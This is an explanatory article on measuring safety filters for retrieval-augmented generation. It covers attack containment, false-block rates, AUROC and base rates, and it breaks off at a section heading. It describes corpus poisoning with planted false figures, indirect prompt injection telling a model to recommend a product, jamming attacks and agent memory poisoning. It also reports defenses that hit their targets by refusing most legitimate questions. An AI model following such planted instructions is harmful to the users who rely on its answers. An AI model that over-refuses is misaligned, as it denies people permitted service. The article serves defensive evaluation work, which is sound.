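# Evaluating safety filters for retrieval-augmented generation by containment, false blocks, human review and cost

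## What does a safety filter in a RAG system decide?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from passages that a search step has fetched from a document collection. Organizations use RAG for in-house knowledge bases, healthcare and online shops, partly because they can update the collection without retraining the model. However, anyone who can add text to the collection may also get it into the model's input. A safety filter is meant to limit the damage. For each question, retrieved passage or draft answer it checks, the filter decides whether to allow it, block it or refer it to a person.

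Developers and researchers usually judge a RAG safety filter by the share of attacks it stops. This measure omits the good documents the filter discards, the legitimate questions it refuses, and the cases it sends to human reviewers who may not have time for them. Measuring these requires specifying what the filter decides and which object each decision applies to.

### One question on its way to an answer

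Suppose an analyst asks what return on equity a power company requested in its 2022 rate case, the proceeding in which a regulator sets the company's prices. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) describes a system for regulatory documents like rate case filings, and the first version of that system uses a very standard RAG design.

The system indexes the documents before anyone asks a question. It converts them to text, cuts the text into chunks of 500 to 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and labels each chunk with details such as the exhibit and the year of the case. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a vector index stores the lists.

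When the analyst's question arrives, the retriever finds chunks whose numbers are close to the question's and combines them with keyword matches. A slower model then scores each candidate together with the question and reorders the list. The top results, typically 15,000 to 25,000 tokens, go into the context, which is the only text available to the language model. Some systems also clean up the results at this point. The recipe in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes removing duplicates, covering different aspects of the question and attaching each passage's source and date. The model then writes its answer, ideally with a citation for each claim.

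An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write this last step as r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q). The model G produces a response r from an instruction i, the retrieved documents D and the question q, and ⊕ means joining them into one input. Much of the security trouble comes from this joining, because it puts the operator's instruction and a stranger's document in the same stretch of text. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, mark two trust boundaries in the pipeline. Outside documents cross the first when they enter the collection, where they can stay for a long time. Passages cross the second when they join the prompt, where they can directly influence the output.

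### What can go wrong

The best-studied threat is the planted false fact. An attacker inserts a passage stating that the company asked for 12% when it actually asked for 10%, and words it so that the retriever will select it for this question. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) cites earlier work in which five such passages per target question produced the attacker's desired answer more than 90% of the time; later attacks need only one passage.

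A planted passage can also carry an instruction, such as to ignore the question and recommend a certain product. This is usually called indirect prompt injection. A third kind of attack, jamming, is meant to make the model refuse to answer, so a filter that responds to the passage by refusing the question gives the attacker what he wanted.

Some harm involves no attacker, because open sources contain abuse and bad advice that a retriever can fetch. *ShieldRAG* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three results: the model declines to answer, gives a worse answer, or repeats the harmful content. Harmless documents can also lead to unsafe responses. An and colleagues put more than 5,000 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without passages from Wikipedia. For one of them, Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% without passages to 9.2% with them, although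 only 5.3% of the retrieved sets of five contained a harmful answer. About four fifths of that model's unsafe responses came from harmless sets. In one case, a model turned a document about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit, and a filter that screens passages would have had nothing to remove.

RAG systems also face other attacks. Of the 38 that Nouyep and colleagues catalogue, 16 try to extract or infer private data, a confidentiality problem that calls for different defenses. The catalogue also suggests that researchers study attacks much more than defenses. Of the 43 publications behind it, 31 concern attacks and 9 concern defenses, and many of the proposed remedies come from the closing pages of attack papers.

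### Where a filter can act and what it has to go on

The earliest a safety filter can act is before a document enters the index, which is the first of three positions where the system described in *TriShieldRAG* (2026) runs checks. A filter at this stage doesn't know what users will ask, and a document it rejects by mistake is missing for every later question. It can check a document's wording, whether it duplicates another document, or where it came from. Checking where it came from requires information that a RAG system does not keep by default. According to *ContextNest* (2026), the standard pipeline has no mechanism for tracking authorship, controlling versions or detecting tampering after a document has entered, so operators have to add a layer that does. Even then, a trusted source can be wrong, or an attacker can take it over.

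After the retriever returns its candidates, a filter can screen them one at a time, taking the question into account. Many such filters rely on wording. A perplexity filter measures how hard a passage is for a language model to predict, on the theory that text built to manipulate a retriever reads strangely. This works against machine-optimized gibberish but much less well against fluent prose. When Kumar and Sahaym applied a perplexity threshold to passages released with PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, it missed every one. RAGuard, another published filter, compares the perplexity of a passage's two halves and also checks how closely the passage matches the question. Yang and colleagues instead train the retriever to score toxicity and discard passages that score above a limit.

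A filter can also compare the passages with one another. TrustRAG sorts them into clusters and removes what looks like a planted group. ReliabilityRAG uses a model to find contradictions between passages and keeps the largest set without any. Agreement is an unreliable sign of truth, though, because five planted passages can all repeat the same false figure. Kumar and Sahaym tested a contradiction check of this kind on general-knowledge questions, with up to five planted passages among ten candidates, and it let 93.5% of the planted passages through. It took about 7.3 seconds per question on a desktop processor, compared with half a second for the perplexity filter.

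The last point at which a filter can act is after the model has drafted its answer. *DCD* (2026) presents a check that compares the question, the retrieved context and the response to catch claims the context does not support. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a system that uses a simpler check on both the question and the answer. It rejects a question if its average similarity to the retrieved passages is below 0.3, and an answer if its similarity to them is below 0.5. These checks are meant to keep the assistant on the subject of railways, not to stop attackers. They are limited against attackers because an answer that repeats a false figure planted in the retrieved passages, such as 12%, can still pass.

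Each type of filter misses different threats, so designers often use several in sequence. *TriShieldRAG* reorders the passages that pass its first check by trust score, then has a panel of language models vote on the remaining passages. Disagreement on the panel can trigger one more round of retrieval. Each added layer can also reject good passages by mistake.

### Six outcomes

A filter at any position in the system receives an item that is either harmful or legitimate, and it can pass, escalate or block that item. Kumar and Sahaym describe a gate with these three actions for retrieved passages. Two kinds of item and three actions give six outcomes, and most of them have their own measure.

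| | Pass | Block | Refer to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful item | A miss, which the miss rate counts | A catch, which contributes to containment | A catch if the reviewer judges correctly; adds to the review load |
| Legitimate item | Normal service, visible in the answered share and clean accuracy | A false block, which the false-block rate counts | A delay; adds to the review load |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate items that it blocks. Containment is the share of attack cases in which the attack fails to achieve its effect. It is related to the miss rate but can differ from it a good deal, because a planted passage that gets through may have no effect on the model, or an attack may succeed even if the filter misses only one of five planted passages. The answered share is the share of questions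 that receive a substantive answer. Clean accuracy is accuracy when no attack is present, with a refusal counting as wrong.

Review load is the number or share of referred cases, plus the time they take. It belongs in the table because a filter can bring both of its error rates to zero by referring everything, since it then never passes a harmful item by itself or blocks a legitimate one. For this reason, Kumar and Sahaym's formula for total harm adds a penalty for each referral.

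Blocks also differ in how final they are. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied detectors that scan prompts for injected instructions, a related but different problem from RAG filtering. They note that a user can sometimes get around a model's refusal by rephrasing, whereas an input that a detector blocks never reaches the model. In RAG, blocking one passage may do no damage if another contains the same information, or it may remove the only correct source.

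### Passages, questions and sessions

All these rates depend on whether one counts single passages or sets of them. If a filter blocks 1% of legitimate passages and each question retrieves ten, about 9.6% of questions lose at least one good passage, assuming the errors are independent. Misses accumulate in the same way, so a filter that catches 90% of planted passages will catch all five in a set only 59% of the time. This also assumes independence, which is doubtful when the five are near-copies.

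Published figures use different units, so a "1% false-positive rate" means something different in each study. Yang and colleagues count an attack on retrieval as successful when at least one poisoned passage appears among the top results for a question, while Kumar and Sahaym report miss rates per passage. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) counts whole sessions. That paper also comes from a neighboring field, since its detectors search the records of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling software tools) for signs of a hijack.

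### Thresholds and AUROC

Most filters produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for blocking. In the railway system, raising the first limit from 0.3 to 0.4 would block more off-topic questions and probably some good ones with unusual phrasing. The operating point is the threshold in use together with the resulting miss and false-block rates. The best operating point depends on how serious each kind of error is in the application.

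Researchers who want to compare filters without choosing a threshold often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of legitimate items blocked at every possible threshold. According to Google's developer documentation, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

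AUROC measures how well a filter ranks poisoned passages above legitimate ones, not whether its threshold is well placed. Kumar and Sahaym trained a scorer and tested it on poisoned medical passages that they had padded with shuffled filler words to match the length of normal documents. The AUROC was 0.953, which most readers would take as a sign of a good filter. At its deployed threshold, the filter missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages. With the threshold set to block 5% of legitimate passages, it would have missed 32.1%. The ranking was somewhat worse on the padded passages, but most of the failure came from a threshold that no longer fitted the scores.

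### When attacks are rare

The base rate is the share of real traffic that is harmful. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 questions are attacks, and a filter catches 99% of attacks and blocks 1% of legitimate questions. It catches about 10 attacks but also blocks about 100 of the 9,990 legitimate questions, so only about one block in eleven is correct.

The general formula for precision, the share of blocked items that really are harmful, is

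precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, c the share of harmful items caught and f the false-block rate. With the same filter and attacks making up one question in ten, precision would be 92%. Nothing about the filter has changed. AUROC would be the same in both situations, too, because, as Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, show with simulated classifiers, it does not depend on the mix of positives and negatives. They count that as a virtue in a measure of skill, and it is one. It just means that AUROC cannot tell an operator how many blocks will be mistakes.

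Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

Recent detectors also have low precision when attacks are rare. One of Shire and Kim's prompt-injection detectors had a precision of 0.893 when one input in ten was an attack, but 0.070 when one in a thousand was. For Abbasi and colleagues' session detectors, an AUROC of 0.879 corresponded to a precision of 0.076 at a 2% attack rate, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Tests rarely use such low attack rates. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. In Kumar and Sahaym's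 RAG experiments, 9% to 75% of the retrieved candidates were poisoned.

### The filter that blocks everything

Any filter will catch every attack if its threshold is low enough. Axelsson illustrates this in a footnote where classifying everyone with a big red nose as a clown finds all the clowns, but also Rudolph the reindeer. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100%. An evaluation that reports only the detection rate cannot distinguish this filter from an excellent one. Of the 21 published evaluations of RAG defenses that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the operating point in use.

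Refusals by the model have the same effect. Gemma-7B looked safe in An and colleagues' tests partly because it was bad at using documents and refused 22.2% of harmless questions. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports defenses for a building-code assistant that met their security target by refusing most queries. These scores look good because the miss rate and the attack success rate (the share of attack cases in which the attacker's intended result appears) are calculated only over attacks. A filter that blocks everything lets no harmful item through, and neither rate counts the legitimate questions it blocks.

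## What counts as containing an attack?

A planted passage does harm only if it gets into the model's context, changes the answer, and leads a person or a program to act on that answer. An evaluator can look for the attack at any of these points. Measured containment tends to be higher at later points, so a containment figure means little unless readers know where it was measured.

Suppose the analyst's office asks 100 questions like the one about the power company's return on equity, and an attacker has planted a false figure for each. The assistant copies its answers into a briefing memo. The planted passage reaches the context for 90 questions, and the answer gives the false figure for 40. A last step compares the memo with the previous year's and drops implausible numbers, which leaves 25 false figures. Containment in this run is 10% measured at the context, 60% at the answer and 75%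 at the action, and a vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three.

### Context, answer and action

Real measurements vary just as widely. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked single malicious instructions through the memory systems of AI agents, which store notes from one session and fetch them in later ones. Agent memory is not RAG, but the path is similar, and the same runs provide a figure for each stage. With the A-MEM memory system, the instruction entered storage in 98.9% of runs. In later tasks, it came back into the context 89.8% of the time, and the agent carried it out 21.0% of the time. Containment was therefore about 10% at the context and 79% at the action. Counted by run, containment at the action drops to about 54%, because the agent obeyed at least once in 45.7% of runs.

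The 79% containment at the action also depended a good deal on how persuasive the test attack was. When the researchers had another model refine the wording of the instruction, retrieval hardly changed (93.4% of later tasks), but the agent obeyed in 44.0% of tasks, more than twice as often as before.

Measuring at the context avoids that problem but counts passages the model might have ignored. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five documents per query in two test collections, SciFact and NFCorpus, about 0.1% of each. In SciFact, a retriever that combined keyword and semantic search put a planted document in the top ten for every query, so containment was zero. Yet for 54.7% of the queries the top ten also held a relevant document, and a model might have answered correctly from it. In NFCorpus,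 9% of queries had no planted document in the top ten, but nearly all of those had no relevant document there either, so containment did not make their contexts useful. For 38% of NFCorpus queries, the retriever found no relevant document even before the attack.

Reporting results for retrieval and output separately shows where a defense could help. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) reports how often poison appears among the retrieved passages and how often answers are correct or manipulated. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) also reports both stages, but for a related kind of system, agents that search the web and write reports. In one attack on the agent Co-STORM, the poisoned page turned up for 60.6% of queries and its content appeared in the report for 30.7%. The agent stored the content every time the page turned up, and the content never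 appeared in the report otherwise, so a filter on search results would have had many chances to stop this attack.

Evaluators who judge agents by their actions have a fairly clear rule for what counts as a successful attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in agents' working material, counts an agent as compromised only if the instruction influences what it does or decides. An agent that quotes the instruction but declines to follow it passes. In ordinary RAG question answering, it is the reader who acts, and experimenters seldom observe readers, so most RAG studies measure only the answer. They then need a rule for which answers count as successful attacks, and that rule matters as much as the stage at which they measure.

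### Building regulations under attack

Yingyan He's pre-registered experiment of November 2026, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, shows how much. It used LightRAG, an open-source system that retrieves chunks of text and also builds a knowledge graph of entities and relations. Short descriptions of these entities and relations go into the context beside the chunks. The documents were official UK guidance on building regulations, which suits this kind of test because a program can check answers such as the minimum width of an escape stair in millimeters.

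The benchmark has 150 questions and four attacks. The first plants passages that repeat a question and state a false value. The second targets the graph by attaching a conflicting claim to something mentioned in several parts of the regulations, such as hot water. The third forges amendment notices, and the fourth adapts its passages to the defense. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, contained none of the correct values and was not a refusal.

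With five passages per question, the text attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, an attack success rate of 0.220. The graph attack succeeded on 22, although He had predicted that it would do better. The planted text reached the model almost every time, even with a single passage per question, and with five passages about 61% of the answers lacked the correct value. Containment of the text attack was therefore near zero when measured by whether the planted text stayed out of the model's context. When measured by the answer, it was 78% if the attacker needed to substitute a particular false value, and about 39% if removing the true value was enough.

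The scoring had a worse problem with the forged amendments. All 18 answers in that part of the experiment repeated the forged value as current, but the success rule recorded no successful attack because the answers also gave the true value, calling it outdated. One type of answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm as the 2019 text, then said that a 2026 amendment had raised it to 900 mm. The scorer marked ten of the 18 answers fully correct, although a reader would presumably have applied the forged figure. The thesis therefore treats the forgeries as individual cases and does not report a rate for them.

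Readers would have had little warning from the tone of the answers, either. Without a defense, poisoning lowered accuracy among answered questions by 21.6 percentage points, but it lowered the share of answers that used firm language ("must", "shall") by only 4.3 points.

### Eight versions of one defense

He then built a defense with three layers. A provenance filter checks that each chunk comes from a document on an approved list and that the document's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, matches the one listed. A graph check deletes numerical relations in the graph that conflict with a table of authoritative values. An answer check uses a language-inference model to test every sentence of the draft against the evidence it cites. If the evidence doesn't support a sentence, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original text.

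The experiment tested all eight combinations of these layers, but only against the graph attack, using 72 poisoned questions and 78 untouched ones, each asked three times. Without defenses, the graph attack's success rate was 0.157, compared with 0.220 for the text attack. To meet He's criterion, a defense had to bring the rate down to half the undefended rate or 0.10, whichever was lower, so the limit was 0.0787.

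| Layers switched on | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| Provenance filter, graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% |
| Provenance filter, answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% |
| Graph check, answer check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% |
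| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% |

Six of the seven defended versions met the criterion. The two that did best on attack success, at zero, answered fewer than one in five poisoned questions correctly. Every version with the answer check met the limit by refusing 69% to 80% of poisoned questions. These versions also refused legitimate questions. With the answer check alone, accuracy on the untouched questions fell from 89.7% to 15.4%.

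The answer check did not recognize false claims in these runs. Its inference model never returned a verdict of contradiction, only neutral verdicts, which mean that it could not confirm a sentence from the cited evidence. In a separate run of the graph attack, turning on all three defense layers cut attack success from 15.7% to zero, but the share of answers without the correct value rose from 53% to 88%.

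This was a hard test of answer checking because LightRAG cites whole files, so the model had to compare each sentence with many unrelated chunks. A checker with exact citations might do much better. The success rate would still be flawed, because it scores a refusal the same as a correct answer.

Counting a refusal as containment is wrong for jamming attacks, where the attacker wants a refusal. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes planted documents designed to make a system reply that the context does not provide enough information, or that answering would be unsafe. An evaluator therefore has to know the attacker's goal before deciding whether a refusal counts as containment.

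### The amendment that was not on the list

The provenance filter did best by a wide margin, without judging any content. In one run, about 55 planted chunks per question were among the candidates, and none reached the context because their documents were not on the approved list. The adaptive attacker gained nothing against the full defense, but this is weak evidence of robustness. The filter had already removed every planted chunk, so the other layers were barely tested.

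On an unpoisoned collection, the filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the configuration He used. The confidence interval extended to a loss of 4.64 percentage points, just within the five-point loss that the registered test allowed. All the documents in that collection were on the approved list, so every chunk had the same trust score and the score could not change their order. The filter also penalizes chunks that rank high on one retrieval path and are missing from others. A variant that used a different path through the graph for this comparison lost 32 points.

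A legitimate document missing from the list is a more realistic problem, because regulations change and somebody has to register each change. He added a genuine 2026 amendment to the index and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. Without the amendment, the system answered 3 correctly. When the amendment was indexed but not registered, the system answered 17 correctly, although the filter should have withheld the amendment. After he registered it, the system answered 16 correctly.

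The filter appears harmless here only because it leaks. When He captured the text that went to the model, the unregistered amendment's distinctive wording was never in the chunks, but it was in the graph's descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where such wording could be traced. LightRAG writes those descriptions when it indexes a document and doesn't record their source, so the filter had nothing to check. Poisoned text got through the same way, and the few attacks that still succeeded against the provenance filter came in answers that cited no planted chunk. In a system without a graph, the filter would probably have stopped this leak but also denied users most of the 14 answers they gained from the amendment.

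The measurement has to cover everything that enters the prompt, including summaries, graph descriptions and notes that the system derived earlier from a document. An evaluator who counted only chunks would have missed some attacks that reached the context in this derived text, and would have reported perfect containment.

### Answers that a defense introduces

A complete count of attacks under a defense doesn't show whether the defense caused some of them. To find out, *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) saves four responses to each question, one for each combination of clean or poisoned retrieval with the defense off or on. The question, the attacker's target answer and the model stay the same.

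Call a response target-positive if it counts as giving the attacker's answer. Under poisoned retrieval, prevention P is the share of all questions where the defense turns a target-positive response into a negative one. Introduction J is the share where it does the reverse. The net reduction is

N = P − J

which equals the target-positive rate without the defense minus the rate with it. The clean-target change H is the rate with the defense minus the rate without it when retrieval is clean. A positive H means that the defense produces more of the attacker's answers even though nobody has attacked.

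Dahal and Xiong applied this to 100 questions from HotpotQA, which often require facts from two documents, and 100 from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries. The planted passages came from PoisonedRAG, and the main model was Llama-3-8B. One defense was an adaptation of TrustRAG, which filters passages and then has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining evidence and its own knowledge. Another, KeywordAgg, follows a published method that has the model answer from passages separately and then combines keywords from those answers. Neither exactly reproduces the original system, so the published defenses' scores may differ.

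On HotpotQA with one planted passage, 60 of the 100 undefended responses contained the attacker's answer. TrustRAG removed it from 20 and introduced it into 20 others, so N was zero. Counting only the attacks that succeeded without a defense would have made TrustRAG appear to stop a third of them. KeywordAgg removed the attacker's answer from 15 responses and introduced it into 15 others. But with five planted passages, TrustRAG removed it from 65 and introduced it into one.

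The model gives the attacker's answer to some questions even when retrieval is clean, and 14 of the 60 target-positive responses were to questions whose clean response was also target-positive. TrustRAG also raised the number of target-positive clean responses from 17 to 29, so H was 12 percentage points. This can distort the sum N + H, which measures how far a defense narrows the gap between poisoned and clean retrieval. TrustRAG scored 12 on it entirely by making the clean responses worse.

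### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

These counts use string matching, which marks a response as target-positive if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in it. If the attacker wanted "Tom Hanks", the response "The retrieved passage names Tom Hanks, but it is probably wrong" counts as a successful attack. TrustRAG is prone to this error because it tends to produce long explanations about conflicting evidence.

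Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of responses that TrustRAG had changed in the HotpotQA test. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the response mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting the poisoned evidence. Their review changed TrustRAG's net gain on these pairs from zero to ten.

They also had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. The results for one planted passage, per 100 questions, were:

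| | String matches | Judged endorsements | Judge uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, no defense | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 10 |
| NQ, KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 | 13 |
| NQ, TrustRAG | 46 | 7 | 11 |

On NQ, KeywordAgg looked slightly better than TrustRAG by string matching but clearly worse by endorsement. The uncertain labels could shrink the differences in endorsement but not reverse them. If every uncertain TrustRAG response on NQ were an endorsement and every uncertain KeywordAgg response were not, TrustRAG would have 18 endorsements and KeywordAgg 20. In the same worst case on HotpotQA, TrustRAG would have 21, compared with 35 without a defense.

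Scoring with a judge sometimes makes a defense look worse. A simple instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the number of successful attacks on HotpotQA from 60 to 72 by string matching, but from 35 to 61 when a judge counted endorsements, so string matching understated the increase.

A scoring rule can also understate an attack on a single response. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes a rule that declares the defense successful whenever the correct answer appears in the response. This rule misses attacks when a hedged response offers both answers, or when the attacker's answer contains the correct one within a longer phrase. The forged building amendments caused a similar error in He's scorer. Scoring rules tend to overcount successful attacks when they match the attacker's words and undercount them when they match the correct words.

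The choice of scorer doesn't always matter. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) scored a defense by exact match and with a model judge, and found different values but the same pattern of results. That defense changes how the model attends to passages. The scorer probably matters more for defenses that make the model discuss the evidence, because those responses can contain the attacker's answer while rejecting it.

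A judge needs checking as well. Dahal and Xiong labeled 100 responses, deliberately including many hard cases, without knowing which defense had produced each one. The judge gave a definite yes or no on endorsement for 69 responses and matched their labels on 64. It was uncertain about 26. The other five had no target to endorse and count as agreement, so overall agreement was 69 of 100. *ToxicRAG* (2026) tested a judge that had to answer true or false on 300 responses that were more typical, 100 from each of three datasets. The judge matched the majority of three researchers in 96, 93 and 96 cases respectively. So a judge seems good enough for counting attacks on typical responses. It is less reliable on responses where scoring rules disagree, which are the ones that decide close comparisons.

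Judging whether a response is correct proved harder. On 200 clean questions from each dataset, the judge could not decide whether TrustRAG's response was correct for 147 HotpotQA questions and 139 NQ questions, compared with 80 and 66 without a defense. TrustRAG clearly reduced endorsements of the attacker's answer, but it may have done so partly by giving vague responses. These data don't show how much useful information its responses still contained.

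### Which figures belong beside an attack success rate

An evaluation should first state which cases its rate covers. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports a bypass rate, the share of attacks that still work under a defense. To save computing, it runs the defense only on cases where the attack worked without one, so the sample cannot include introduced answers. Calculated this way by string matching, TrustRAG's bypass rate on HotpotQA would be 40 out of 60, which would omit the 20 answers TrustRAG introduced. An evaluation should therefore run the defense on every question, clean and poisoned, and report P, J and H separately.

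Accuracy can also mislead when it leaves out refusals. In He's experiment, the provenance filter combined with the answer check got 84.0% of the poisoned questions it answered right, and the filter alone got 85.6%. When refusals count as wrong, the combination drops to 19.4% and the filter stays at 85.6%. Reporting the share of questions answered and the accuracy over all questions, for both poisoned and clean retrieval, shows this difference and takes almost no extra work.

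Reports of the rate should also describe the attack, including its goal and the number of planted passages. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for an unusual gap between retrieval scores and makes the system refuse when it finds one. On HotpotQA, with the same threshold in both tests, it intercepted 59 of 60 target-positive responses when one passage was planted and none of 96 when five were. The five planted passages made up the whole context, so there was no gap between poisoned and legitimate passages to detect.

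Finally, a reader needs to know where attack success was measured, how it was scored and, if a model did the scoring, how often it agreed with people and how many cases it left undecided. Most of this fits on one line. For He's full defense against the graph attack, measured at the answer by matching values, the line would be 0% attack success, 20% answered, 17% correct. For the provenance filter alone, it would be 2.3% attack success, 100% answered, 86% correct. Few operators who saw both lines would choose the full defense, despite its 0% attack success.

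## How often does a filter discard legitimate passages, and what does that cost the answer?

He's provenance filter reduced accuracy only slightly on clean documents because someone had listed the approved documents in advance. Most filters have to judge a passage by its wording or by how it compares with the others, and they discard some legitimate passages along with the planted ones. How much this harms the answers depends on how the losses are spread over questions and on whether another passage supplies the same information.

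### From passages to questions

The false-block rate per passage, f, is the share of legitimate passages that a filter discards. The false-block rate per question is the share of legitimate questions that lose at least one such passage. (The system may still answer these questions. Refusals are a separate cost.) If the filter's errors are independent, each passage survives with probability 1 − f, and all k passages retrieved for a question survive with probability (1 − f)^k. Therefore

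share of questions that lose a passage = 1 − (1 − f)^k

| False-block rate per passage | 5 passages | 10 passages | 30 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 26.0% |
| 2.2% | 10.5% | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 78.5% |

The system for regulatory documents puts roughly thirty passages into its context, so a filter there would need a very low false-block rate per passage for most contexts to keep all their legitimate passages.

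Errors are rarely independent, so the share of questions affected depends on how they cluster. If each question retrieves k legitimate passages and the filter wrongly discards a fraction f of them overall, the share ranges from f, when every affected question loses all its passages, to k × f, when none loses more than one. With ten passages per question and a false-block rate of 2.2%, between 2.2% and 22% of questions could lose at least one legitimate passage.

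A false-block rate that looks low per passage can be high per question. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports that its filter kept most benign evidence under attack, losing at most 10%. At that 10% ceiling, a question with five clean passages would lose at least one of them 41% of the time, assuming independence. The rate also varies with the type of document. When Kumar and Sahaym tested DRS, a published filter, it blocked 3.5% of clean medical passages and 15.4% of clean general-knowledge passages.

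### Four defenses with nobody attacking

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured how defenses affect harmless traffic. These defenses protect an AI agent's memory rather than a RAG collection, but one works much like a passage filter.

The test used the first 150 turns of five long conversations from LoCoMo, a public set of dialogues with questions about them. A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, extracted memories from each turn, and the system retrieved the ten memories most similar to each question. The same model wrote the answers and ran the defenses that needed a model. Three runs of 255 questions produced 765 graded answers for each defense.

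Two of the defenses never blocked anything. One looked for eight text patterns typical of injected instructions, and the harmless conversation contained none. The other blocked turns that did not come from the user, but LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from, so the system treated every turn as the user's and the defense could not have blocked any. An anomaly detector, which asked the model whether each turn looked suspicious, blocked 9 of 2,250 turns, the same three in every run.

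The fourth defense, a reranker, acted after retrieval. It prompted the model with one memory at a time and a warning that some memories might be planted, and the model chose whether to trust or drop each one. The reranker dropped 169 of the 7,650 memories it checked, or 2.2%, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory.

If the errors were independent, 20% of the questions, or 153 of 765, would have lost at least one memory, but only 114 did. The drops were bunched, so an affected question lost about 1.5 memories on average, compared with 1.1 under independence. Some of the bunching was between conversations. Two of the five accounted for 126 of the 169 drops, and another had only four. However, applying the formula to each conversation separately still predicts 19.5%, so differences between conversations explain very little. Most of the bunching must have come from questions that retrieved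 several rejected memories at once. This makes sense because the reranker did not take the question into account and tended to reject the same memory whenever it came up, 2.4 times on average, and memories about one subject tend to come up together. The same thing probably happens in RAG when several chunks come from one oddly worded document.

Nearly all the drops were mistakes. An outside annotator who did not know how the answers had turned out checked a sample of 50 and was unsure about four, which Bhowmik then decided. The memory's content justified only two of the drops. The other 48 were false blocks. In 26 of these the lost memory had some bearing on the question, and in 22 it had none.

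Bhowmik suggests that the reranker went wrong because it judged short fragments without their context. It received neither the question nor the turn that a memory came from, whereas the anomaly detector received the whole turn. The two defenses also used different prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of context from that of the prompt. Supplying the question and the source turn might help, but it would use more tokens, and Bhowmik did not test it.

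The defenses added few tokens. The anomaly detector added 1.5% to the undefended agent's token use, the reranker 3.0%, and all four defenses together 4.5%. These percentages don't apply to RAG, because the agent also uses tokens to extract memories from every turn. A RAG system doesn't do this when it answers a question, so the same checks would make up a larger share of its token use.

### What "no detectable loss" allows

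The reranker had no detectable effect on accuracy. On the 200 questions answerable from the conversations, accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8). The answers to four questions changed from right to wrong, and the answers to six changed from wrong to right.

This result makes a loss of five points unlikely but is consistent with a loss of one or two. The interval also includes a loss of 2.6 points. Since only 14.9% of questions lost a memory, a loss that size would mean that roughly one in six of the affected questions went from right to wrong, after subtracting any that improved. In the audit, 3 of the 50 drops came with an answer that was correct without the reranker and wrong with it. If that share held for all 169 drops, the reranker would have spoiled about ten of the 765 answers, a loss of 1.3 points, which is also within the interval. This estimate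 is crude because some answers change between runs for no clear reason.

Bhowmik computed the interval by resampling questions within the same five conversations, so it gives little indication of how the result would vary with other conversations, let alone with a legal archive.

Apparent gains need the same caution. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points with the anomaly detector, and the interval (+0.4 to +9.1) excludes zero, but the detector blocked only three turns per run. Bhowmik doesn't count the gain as a benefit, because blocking a turn changes which memories the system extracts afterward. In one conversation, accuracy rose by 9.1 points even with the origin check, which never blocked anything.

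An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. However, the reranker's verdicts and answers came from GPT-4o mini, while the undefended baseline came from Gemini. Bhowmik ran GPT-4o mini without any defense and found that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points.

### Removing the passage that matters most

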